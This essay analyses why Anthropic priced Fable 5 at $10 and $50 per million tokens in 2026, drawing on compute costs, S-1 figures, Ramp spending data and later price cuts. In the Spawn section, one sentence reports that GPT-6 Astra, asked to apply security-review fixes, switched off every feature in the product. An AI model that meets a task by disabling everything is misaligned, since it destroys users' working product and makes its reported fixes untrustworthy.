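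In the third quarter, Anthropic had to spend $5 billion, half of its compute bill, on short-term compute at prices well above those in its long-term contracts. This suggests that the company was turning customers away or expected to.

Strauss and O'Reilly compare Anthropic to an airline, which pays for its planes whether or not the seats are full. One more passenger costs almost nothing when there are empty seats, but on a full plane each seat is worth whatever the next passenger would have paid. Similarly, when every chip is busy, serving one more request means delaying or refusing another, so a seller can sensibly charge more than the hardware costs.

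But a shortage makes every hour of chip time more valuable, whichever model is running, so it doesn't by itself explain why Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. If the two models need the same compute per token, a customer who switches to Opus 4.8 uses just as much capacity and pays Anthropic half as much. Charging more for Fable 5 frees up chips only if Fable 5 uses more of them, or if the price keeps some people from using Claude at all. The rationing explanation therefore depends mostly on the claim that Fable 5 needs more compute per token.

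The price also stayed the same as supply changed. Anthropic extended or widened subscribers' access three times in July, when it said it was adding capacity, but didn't change the token price. Axios reported that the base price was still $10 and $50 when Fable 5.1 came out in September. Anthropic rationed subscribers' access through end dates and the half-limit rather than through price.

The 50% batch discount does look like rationing, because it rewards customers for submitting work that can wait until the chips are less busy. Pricing Innovation predicts that AI will be priced like electricity, with more discounts at quiet times. It also predicts that unit prices will rise as a customer uses more, but Fable 5's price per token was the same at any volume, except that large customers could negotiate discounts.

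### Did Anthropic charge what customers would pay?

A company can set its price by what customers will pay rather than by its costs. If Fable 5 could finish work that Opus 4.8 couldn't, some customers would pay double for it even if it cost Anthropic no more to run. Royal argues in *Fable 5 Just Dropped* that a token that does more is worth more.

Royal cites an early tester who reported that Fable 5 got nearly as far in 36 hours as GPT-5.5 had in four days, with a third of the reasoning tokens. At list prices of $50 per million tokens for Fable 5 and $30 for GPT-5.5, Fable 5's reasoning tokens would cost 44% less than GPT-5.5's for that work. But this is a single case that Anthropic used in its launch material, and other tasks didn't show similar savings.

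A high price is easier to justify when the model is compared with human labour. Stripe, the payments company, told Anthropic that Fable 5 had made a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, and that a team would have needed more than two months to do it by hand. If that team had five engineers who each cost $15,000 a month, two months of their work would cost $150,000. That money would buy over 100 billion tokens at $1.27 per million, the average in Willison's long coding session. If Fable 5 is more likely than Opus 4.8 to get a job like this right, whether it costs twice as much hardly matters.

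Anthropic's customers also tend to want its newest models. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of its revenue came from models six months old or less. The number of companies spending over $1 million a year with Anthropic doubled between February and early April, which Futurum takes as a sign of pricing power. SemiAnalysis' *Anthropic 3Q26 Profit Over 1B* also lists pricing power among Anthropic's strengths.

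A week before the launch, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported that companies were becoming alarmed at their AI spending. When the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies, 40% said AI had cut their costs by less than 10%. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". Davies quotes a Reddit user who had "no reason to use this without a trust fund", and reports that OpenAI was considering price cuts.

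Anthropic couldn't charge whatever it liked, but it didn't have to match GPT-5.5's price. At $10 and $50, Fable 5 was expensive enough that customers would save it for difficult work, and Opus 4.8 was still available at half the price for everything else. Companies often sell a better version alongside a cheaper one to earn more from the customers who care least about price.

### What the securities filing shows

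On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed an S-1, the document an American company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, and added third-quarter results a week later. According to Strauss and O'Reilly, the filing doesn't include how many tokens Anthropic served or what a token cost. They note that oil companies must disclose their production and average cost per barrel, and they want AI companies to do the same for tokens.

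The filing gives the total spent on compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports the figure for the first half of the year. *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra, reports the third-quarter figure and the second-quarter ratio of revenue to compute. Together, the two sources give the split by quarter.

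| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue | Operating result | Fable 5 available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 72% | −$1.7 billion | No |
| April–June | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 48% | +$1.0 billion | Parts of four days |
| July–September | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% | −$0.6 billion | From July 1 |

The compute figure includes training and research as well as serving customers, so serving cost at most 48 cents of each dollar of revenue in the second quarter. Anthropic therefore charged customers, on average, at least twice what it spent on computing to serve them. But Fable 5 was on sale for only a few days of that quarter, so this ratio mostly reflects Opus and the cheaper models.

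Compute took a larger share of revenue in the third quarter, Fable 5's first full quarter of availability. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that Anthropic returned to an operating loss. Anthropic attributed the lower margin mainly to short-term compute, which Rijo (2026) also links to the loss in the title of *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. If that capacity had cost half as much under a long-term contract, the quarter's compute bill would have been about 43% of revenue, lower than in the spring. The operating loss also includes about $2 billion of share donations unrelated to running models.

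PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), published before the public filing, put Anthropic's second-quarter gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, at about 44%. That now looks low, because 52% of revenue was left even after paying for all compute, including training. The estimate could still be right if other direct costs were large. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the Amazon, Google and Microsoft marketplaces, and Strauss and O'Reilly note that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it pays each company.

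The 85% in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is at the other extreme. It can't be Anthropic's company-wide margin after all compute costs, because those took between 48% and 72% of revenue in each quarter, and it doesn't show that 85% of Fable 5's price was profit.

Anthropic's future compute contracts are much larger than anything it has spent so far. The November amendment lists commitments of $895.4 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the figure in the original filing at roughly $800 billion. About $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September, an average of $17.5 billion a quarter, compared with a compute bill of $9.9 billion in the third quarter.

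These contracts can't directly explain the June price, because most of the capacity hadn't arrived, but they do change Anthropic's incentives. Kahn (2026) warns in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the contracts could squeeze margins if demand slows, since customers can leave at any time. Anthropic had little reason to cut prices while it was short of chips, but if chips sat idle, it would be better off selling tokens cheaply than not selling them.

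### How much of the price was cost?

Anthropic's accounts combine every model, so they are consistent with very different costs for Fable 5. 22V Research assumes that half of Anthropic's compute goes to paying customers, which would put the cost of serving them at about 29% of revenue in the third quarter. If the same share applied to Opus 4.8, a million output tokens, sold for $25, would cost $7.25 to produce. The table shows what Fable 5's output would then cost if it needed the same compute per token as Opus 4.8, twice as much or four times as much.

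| Compute per token, compared with Opus 4.8 | Cost per million output tokens | Left from the $50 price |
|---|---|---|
| Same | $7.25 | $42.75 |
| Twice as much | $14.50 | $35.50 |
| Four times as much | $29.00 | $21.00 |

If Fable 5 needed the same compute as Opus 4.8, the entire $25 increase was extra margin. If it needed twice as much, Anthropic's percentage margin was the same on both models. If it needed four times as much, the percentage margin was lower, but Anthropic still earned more than the $17.75 it made on the same number of Opus 4.8 tokens.

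The batch price gives some reason to doubt the highest cost figure, $29 per million tokens. Anthropic sold the same output for $25 per million to customers who could wait, so at that cost it would have lost money on those sales. The figure could still be right for standard requests, because batch work can fill idle time and is cheaper to serve. But unless Anthropic sold batch jobs at a loss, it could produce Fable 5's output for no more than half the standard price when it didn't have to answer immediately.

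## Did customers pay the price, and did it last?

Most business spending on Claude still went to cheaper models. In July 2026, its first full month on sale, Fable 5 accounted for 8.0% of Anthropic spending among customers of Ramp, an American payments company, compared with 28.0% for Opus 4.8. *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Ramp's breakdown. Anthropic charged $10 and $50 for its newest Fable model for five months, then cut the price by a fifth in November.

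### What Ramp's figures cover

| Model | Share of Anthropic spending, July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 28.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 8.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6.9% |
| Sonnet 5 | 3.6% |
| Opus 5 (released July 24) | 3.5% |
| Four other listed models | 4.7% |
| Not listed | 37.0% |

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* gives Fable 5 a larger share, 11.4% of the dollars spent on Anthropic models and 6% of the tokens. The unlisted 37% probably explains most of the difference. Some of it must be spending that Ramp can't assign to a model, such as flat-rate subscriptions. Leaving out the whole 37% would raise the smaller share to 12.7%.

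The 11.4% and 6% figures imply that businesses paid about twice as much per token for Fable 5 as they did, on average, for Anthropic's other models.

Ramp has billing data from about 70,000 companies. Its figures on individual models come from a product that helps companies manage their token spending. Its users are somewhat more technical than Ramp's usual sample, so Ramp thinks Fable 5's real share was even lower.

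But the data also miss some use of the model. Until July 19, Anthropic included Fable 5 in most paid subscriptions, so an employee could use it heavily without the company buying any tokens. Ramp's sample leaves out consumers and foreign businesses, and it may miss some of what companies buy through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The 8% and 11.4% are best read as estimates of what American companies chose to pay for, rather than of how much people used Fable 5.

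The same customers spent about three quarters as much on Fable 5 as on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up 23% of their spending on OpenAI models. Since Ramp puts Fable 5's price at twice Sol's, they probably bought between two and three times as many Sol tokens as Fable 5 tokens.

### Slow uptake and fast-growing revenue

Hammond (2026) reported in the Financial Times that Fable 5's share had levelled off at about 11% by late August. Companies had adopted Anthropic's earlier top models faster. Analysts and Anthropic investors said this was because Fable 5 was expensive and older models could do most of the work. Miles Clements, a partner at the investment firm Accel, which has put close to $1 billion into Anthropic, said that "most people don't need to operate at the frontier".

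Anthropic was still growing fast. It told shareholders that its annualised revenue reached $65 billion in July, up from $47 billion in May, although the most optimistic investors had hoped for more than $80 billion. If Ramp's customers were typical, Fable 5 was earning between $5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. Fortune (2026) also wrote that the model was "surely raking in the dough" even though its share had stalled.

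Factors other than price also held Fable 5 back. Ara Kharazian, Ramp's economist, told the Financial Times that data retention rules had hurt it. Anthropic itself set the 30-day rule, although Hammond attributes the rules to the Trump administration. The suspension had also given companies a reason to be wary of depending on the model, but Hammond's sources thought this mattered less by August.

Companies can also be slow to change models for ordinary reasons. In July, Ramp's customers spent nearly as much on Opus 4.5 and 4.6 together (7.6%) as on Fable 5, although Opus 4.8 was newer and had the same price per token. Some may have had a good reason to stay, since the older models' tokenizer made the same text cheaper to send.

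The strongest evidence that price mattered comes from Opus 5. Anthropic released it on July 24 at half the price of Fable 5, and in the last eight days of the month it accounted for 3.5% of companies' spending on Anthropic. If spending was even through the month, companies spent about 70% more per day on Opus 5 than on Fable 5. By late August, according to Hammond, Opus 5 had passed Fable 5 in business spending. But Opus 5 also had no 30-day retention rule, so its success can't be attributed to price alone.

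Ramp concluded that Fable 5 had revealed "a new upper bound" on what businesses would pay for AI, but one month of data was too little to support that. OpenAI evidently disagreed, because it gave its own top model the same price in September.

### Who complained, and who spent $3 million a month

Anthropic defended the price before anyone complained about it. On launch day, it said a more capable model would give customers a "lower overall cost per task", according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In Cursor's tests, this was true only for customers who turned down the effort setting.

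Subscribers complained about their allowances. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, rjcorwin describes running a Fable 5 agent day and night on the $200 plan to build a game, which used up roughly half the weekly allowance in 48 hours. In July, Anthropic limited Fable 5 to half the weekly allowance, so the same run would have used all the Fable 5 the plan allowed for the week. The agent also needed supervision, because it couldn't tell that it had made the cars drive sideways.

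Spawn, an online game whose players change the game world by describing what they want, is at the other extreme. Willison (2026) summarises an account by Jacob Sansbury in *43 posts tagged “claude-mythos-fable”*. According to Sansbury, a swarm of agents running on Fable develops the game, and their tokens cost over $3 million a month. He says this is 30 times the company's payroll, which would make the payroll about $100,000 a month.

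Very few businesses spend nearly that much. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the top 1% of its customers spent a median of $7,976 per employee on AI in July. If Spawn's staff cost $10,000 a month each, the company was spending $300,000 per employee, nearly 40 times as much.

Spawn relies on agents that need very little supervision. They read the error logs and bug reports, change the live game and release new versions every hour, and the company treats an hour without a release as a serious incident. Sansbury says Fable 5, and later Fable 5.1, made this possible. Opus 5.5 wasn't quite good enough. When GPT-6 Astra, which had the same token price as Fable, was asked to apply the fixes from a security review, it switched off every feature in the product.

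For Spawn, a cheaper model that failed more often was not good value. But Spawn is a game, and it can undo a bad change in 30 seconds. Willison has trouble imagining the same approach for software where mistakes matter more. His summary doesn't include Spawn's revenue, so it's unclear whether the game earns back what the agents cost.

Some heavy users avoided API prices by using a subscription. The company Puter used an estimated $25,000 worth of Opus and Fable tokens to get Firefox running inside another browser, but Willison notes that the actual cost was much lower with a Max subscription. Projects like this show how much people wanted the model, but not whether they would pay $50 per million tokens for it.

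### Breunig's "free lunch"

Drew Breunig, a writer on AI whom Willison quotes, argues in *Fable & The End of the Free Lunch* that Fable 5's price changed how developers work. Before Fable, developers had little reason to spend weeks improving the software around a model, such as the code that selects which files to give it, because a better model would soon arrive at the same price or less and fix most of the problems.

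Fable 5 was a big improvement but cost twice as much as Opus, and Breunig found Opus and several rivals good enough for most code. Developers therefore had to decide which work justified the higher price.

Suppose a team has 100 coding tasks a month, of which 10 are too hard for Opus 4.8. At Cursor's June averages, doing all 100 costs $1,081 with Fable 5 and $441 with Opus 4.8. Using Fable 5 for only the 10 hard tasks and Opus 4.8 for the rest costs $505 in total. The team gets nearly all the benefit of Fable 5 for less than half the price, provided it can tell in advance which tasks are hard. If it sends a hard task to Opus 4.8 first, it pays for the failed attempt and then for Fable 5 as well.

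One way to avoid guessing is to use Fable 5.2 as an adviser, as Franzen describes. A cheaper model calls it when stuck, so the expensive model works on only the difficult parts of a job.

Many companies seem to have reached Breunig's conclusion. it-daily's *Growing price pressure in the AI market* describes the spread of "model routing", in which software sends simple requests to cheap models. Some businesses told Ramp they had made a cheaper model the default for all their staff. The average price Ramp's customers paid, across all AI companies, fell from $1.15 per million tokens in March to $0.68 around the start of September. That 41% drop combines price cuts with a shift towards cheaper models, so it doesn't measure either one alone.

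Ramp's other figures support the argument less clearly. Its group of frontier models, which includes Opus, Fable and Sol, accounted for 45% of tokens. That was down from a peak of 53% in August but still higher than at the start of July, before Fable 5's return, even if companies were choosing the cheaper models in the group. Breunig's "free lunch" also came back sooner than the title suggests, because Anthropic was selling Opus 5 at the old Opus price within seven weeks of Fable 5's launch.

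### Later prices

The table gives the standard API prices per million tokens at each release. The last two columns show what the earlier request of 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost at those prices, first without caching and then with 180,000 of the input tokens already cached.

| Model | Released in 2026 | Input | Output | Cache read | Request, no caching | Request, mostly cached |
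|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | June 9 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.38 |
| Opus 5 | July 24 | $5 | $25 | $0.50 | $1.50 | $0.69 |
| Fable 5.1 | September 1 | $10 | $50 | $0.25 | $3.00 | $1.25 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | $10 | $50 | $1.00 | $3.00 | $1.38 |
| Opus 5.5 | September 22 | $4 | $20 | $0.20 | $1.20 | $0.52 |
| Fable 5.2 | November 9 | $8 | $40 | $0.20 | $2.40 | $1.00 |

Fable 5 is still on sale. Anthropic doesn't appear to have cut its price, so anyone still using it pays 25% more for new input and output than they would on Fable 5.2, and five times as much for cached text. The main reason to stay on Fable 5 is to avoid retesting software that already works.

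Opus 5 didn't change Fable 5's price, but it gave customers a similar model for much less. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) quotes Anthropic's pitch of "frontier intelligence... at half the price" of Fable 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* calls Opus 5 better than Fable 5 at many tasks. For a customer who could use either model, the price of the example request fell from $3.00 in early July to $1.50 by the end of the month.

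With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut the price of cache reads by 75% and left its other prices unchanged. It estimated that typical workloads would cost 25% less and highly agentic ones up to about 45% less, according to the announcement quoted by 9to5Mac. A 25% saving implies that cache reads had made up a third of a typical bill. The cost of the 100-step coding job fell from $10.82 to $5.70, or 47%, which is close to the higher estimate. The lawyer's first question cost the same as it had in June because it reused no text.

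OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, and its *GPT-6 Astra* page lists the same prices as Fable 5, including $1 for cached input. Willison (2026) called the model "clearly OpenAI's Fable competitor" in *GPT‑6 Astra*. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, warns that OpenAI applies different rates to the whole request once a prompt passes 272,000 input tokens. Fable has no such threshold.

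OpenAI also defended the price much as Anthropic had in June. It said Astra would finish jobs with fewer tokens and retries. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that "pricing tokens doesn't make any sense" because buyers should look at the cost of a finished task.

Fable 5.2 was the first Fable model with lower prices for new input and output. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, calculates that it costs 20% less than Astra for ordinary tokens and 80% less for cached ones. Forlini says the larger saving applies to prompts with a lot of information, but a long document gets only the 20% saving the first time it is sent. The saving is large for an agent that keeps rereading its own history. The 100-step job costs $4.56 on Fable 5.2 and would cost $10.82 on Astra, if Astra took the same steps and used as many tokens.

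Anthropic says Fable 5.2 now has a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as fast and costs more than the June price, at $16 for input and $80 for output. The example request costs $4.80 in this mode.

### Why did Anthropic cut prices?

Anthropic presented the cuts as savings for customers and doesn't appear to have said that its own costs had fallen. One sign that they had is Anthropic's claim, reported by Franzen, that the 5.2 models generate tokens up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models. If the same chips now produce 30% more tokens in total, each token costs 23% less to make, which would cover the 20% price cut. But Anthropic could also have achieved that speed by having fewer customers share the chips, which raises the cost per token.

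The cut in cache prices also has more than one possible explanation. A redesign that made stored conversations smaller or quicker to read could explain why Fable 5.1's cache reads cost so much less while its other prices stayed the same. If Anthropic had found a cheaper way to store text for every model, it could have lowered the price on Fable 5 too, but it may have kept the old price there to encourage customers to move to Fable 5.1.

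Competition explains the timing better. OpenAI had cut the price of its small model, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% in the summer, and by September GPT-5.6 Sol had a promotional price of $4 and $20. Anthropic then set the same price for Opus 5.5. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol at $2 and $10, according to Yotta Labs (2026), an AI infrastructure company. Cheap Chinese models put pressure on both companies. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Axios described the lower costs and the other changes as ways to keep customers.

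By November, Anthropic had more reason to worry about losing customers. Its revenue growth had slowed from 147% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Forlini links the launch of Fable 5.2 to that slowdown and to reports that OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was gaining on Claude Code because it was cheaper. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public.

The size of the cuts suggests the same thing. Anthropic cut the input and output prices of both Opus and Fable by exactly 20%, which kept Fable at twice the price of Opus. As with the launch prices, such a round number is unlikely to come from running costs alone. Computing costs also rose as a share of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter, when the first cuts took effect, although expensive short-term contracts could have hidden real savings.

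Competition at the top of the market took longer to affect the price. In September, OpenAI matched Fable's price instead of undercutting it, and both companies then charged $10 and $50 for two months. Lower running costs probably helped Anthropic afford its November price cut, but the pressure to make it most likely came from OpenAI and from customers who had found that they could do most of their work with something cheaper.
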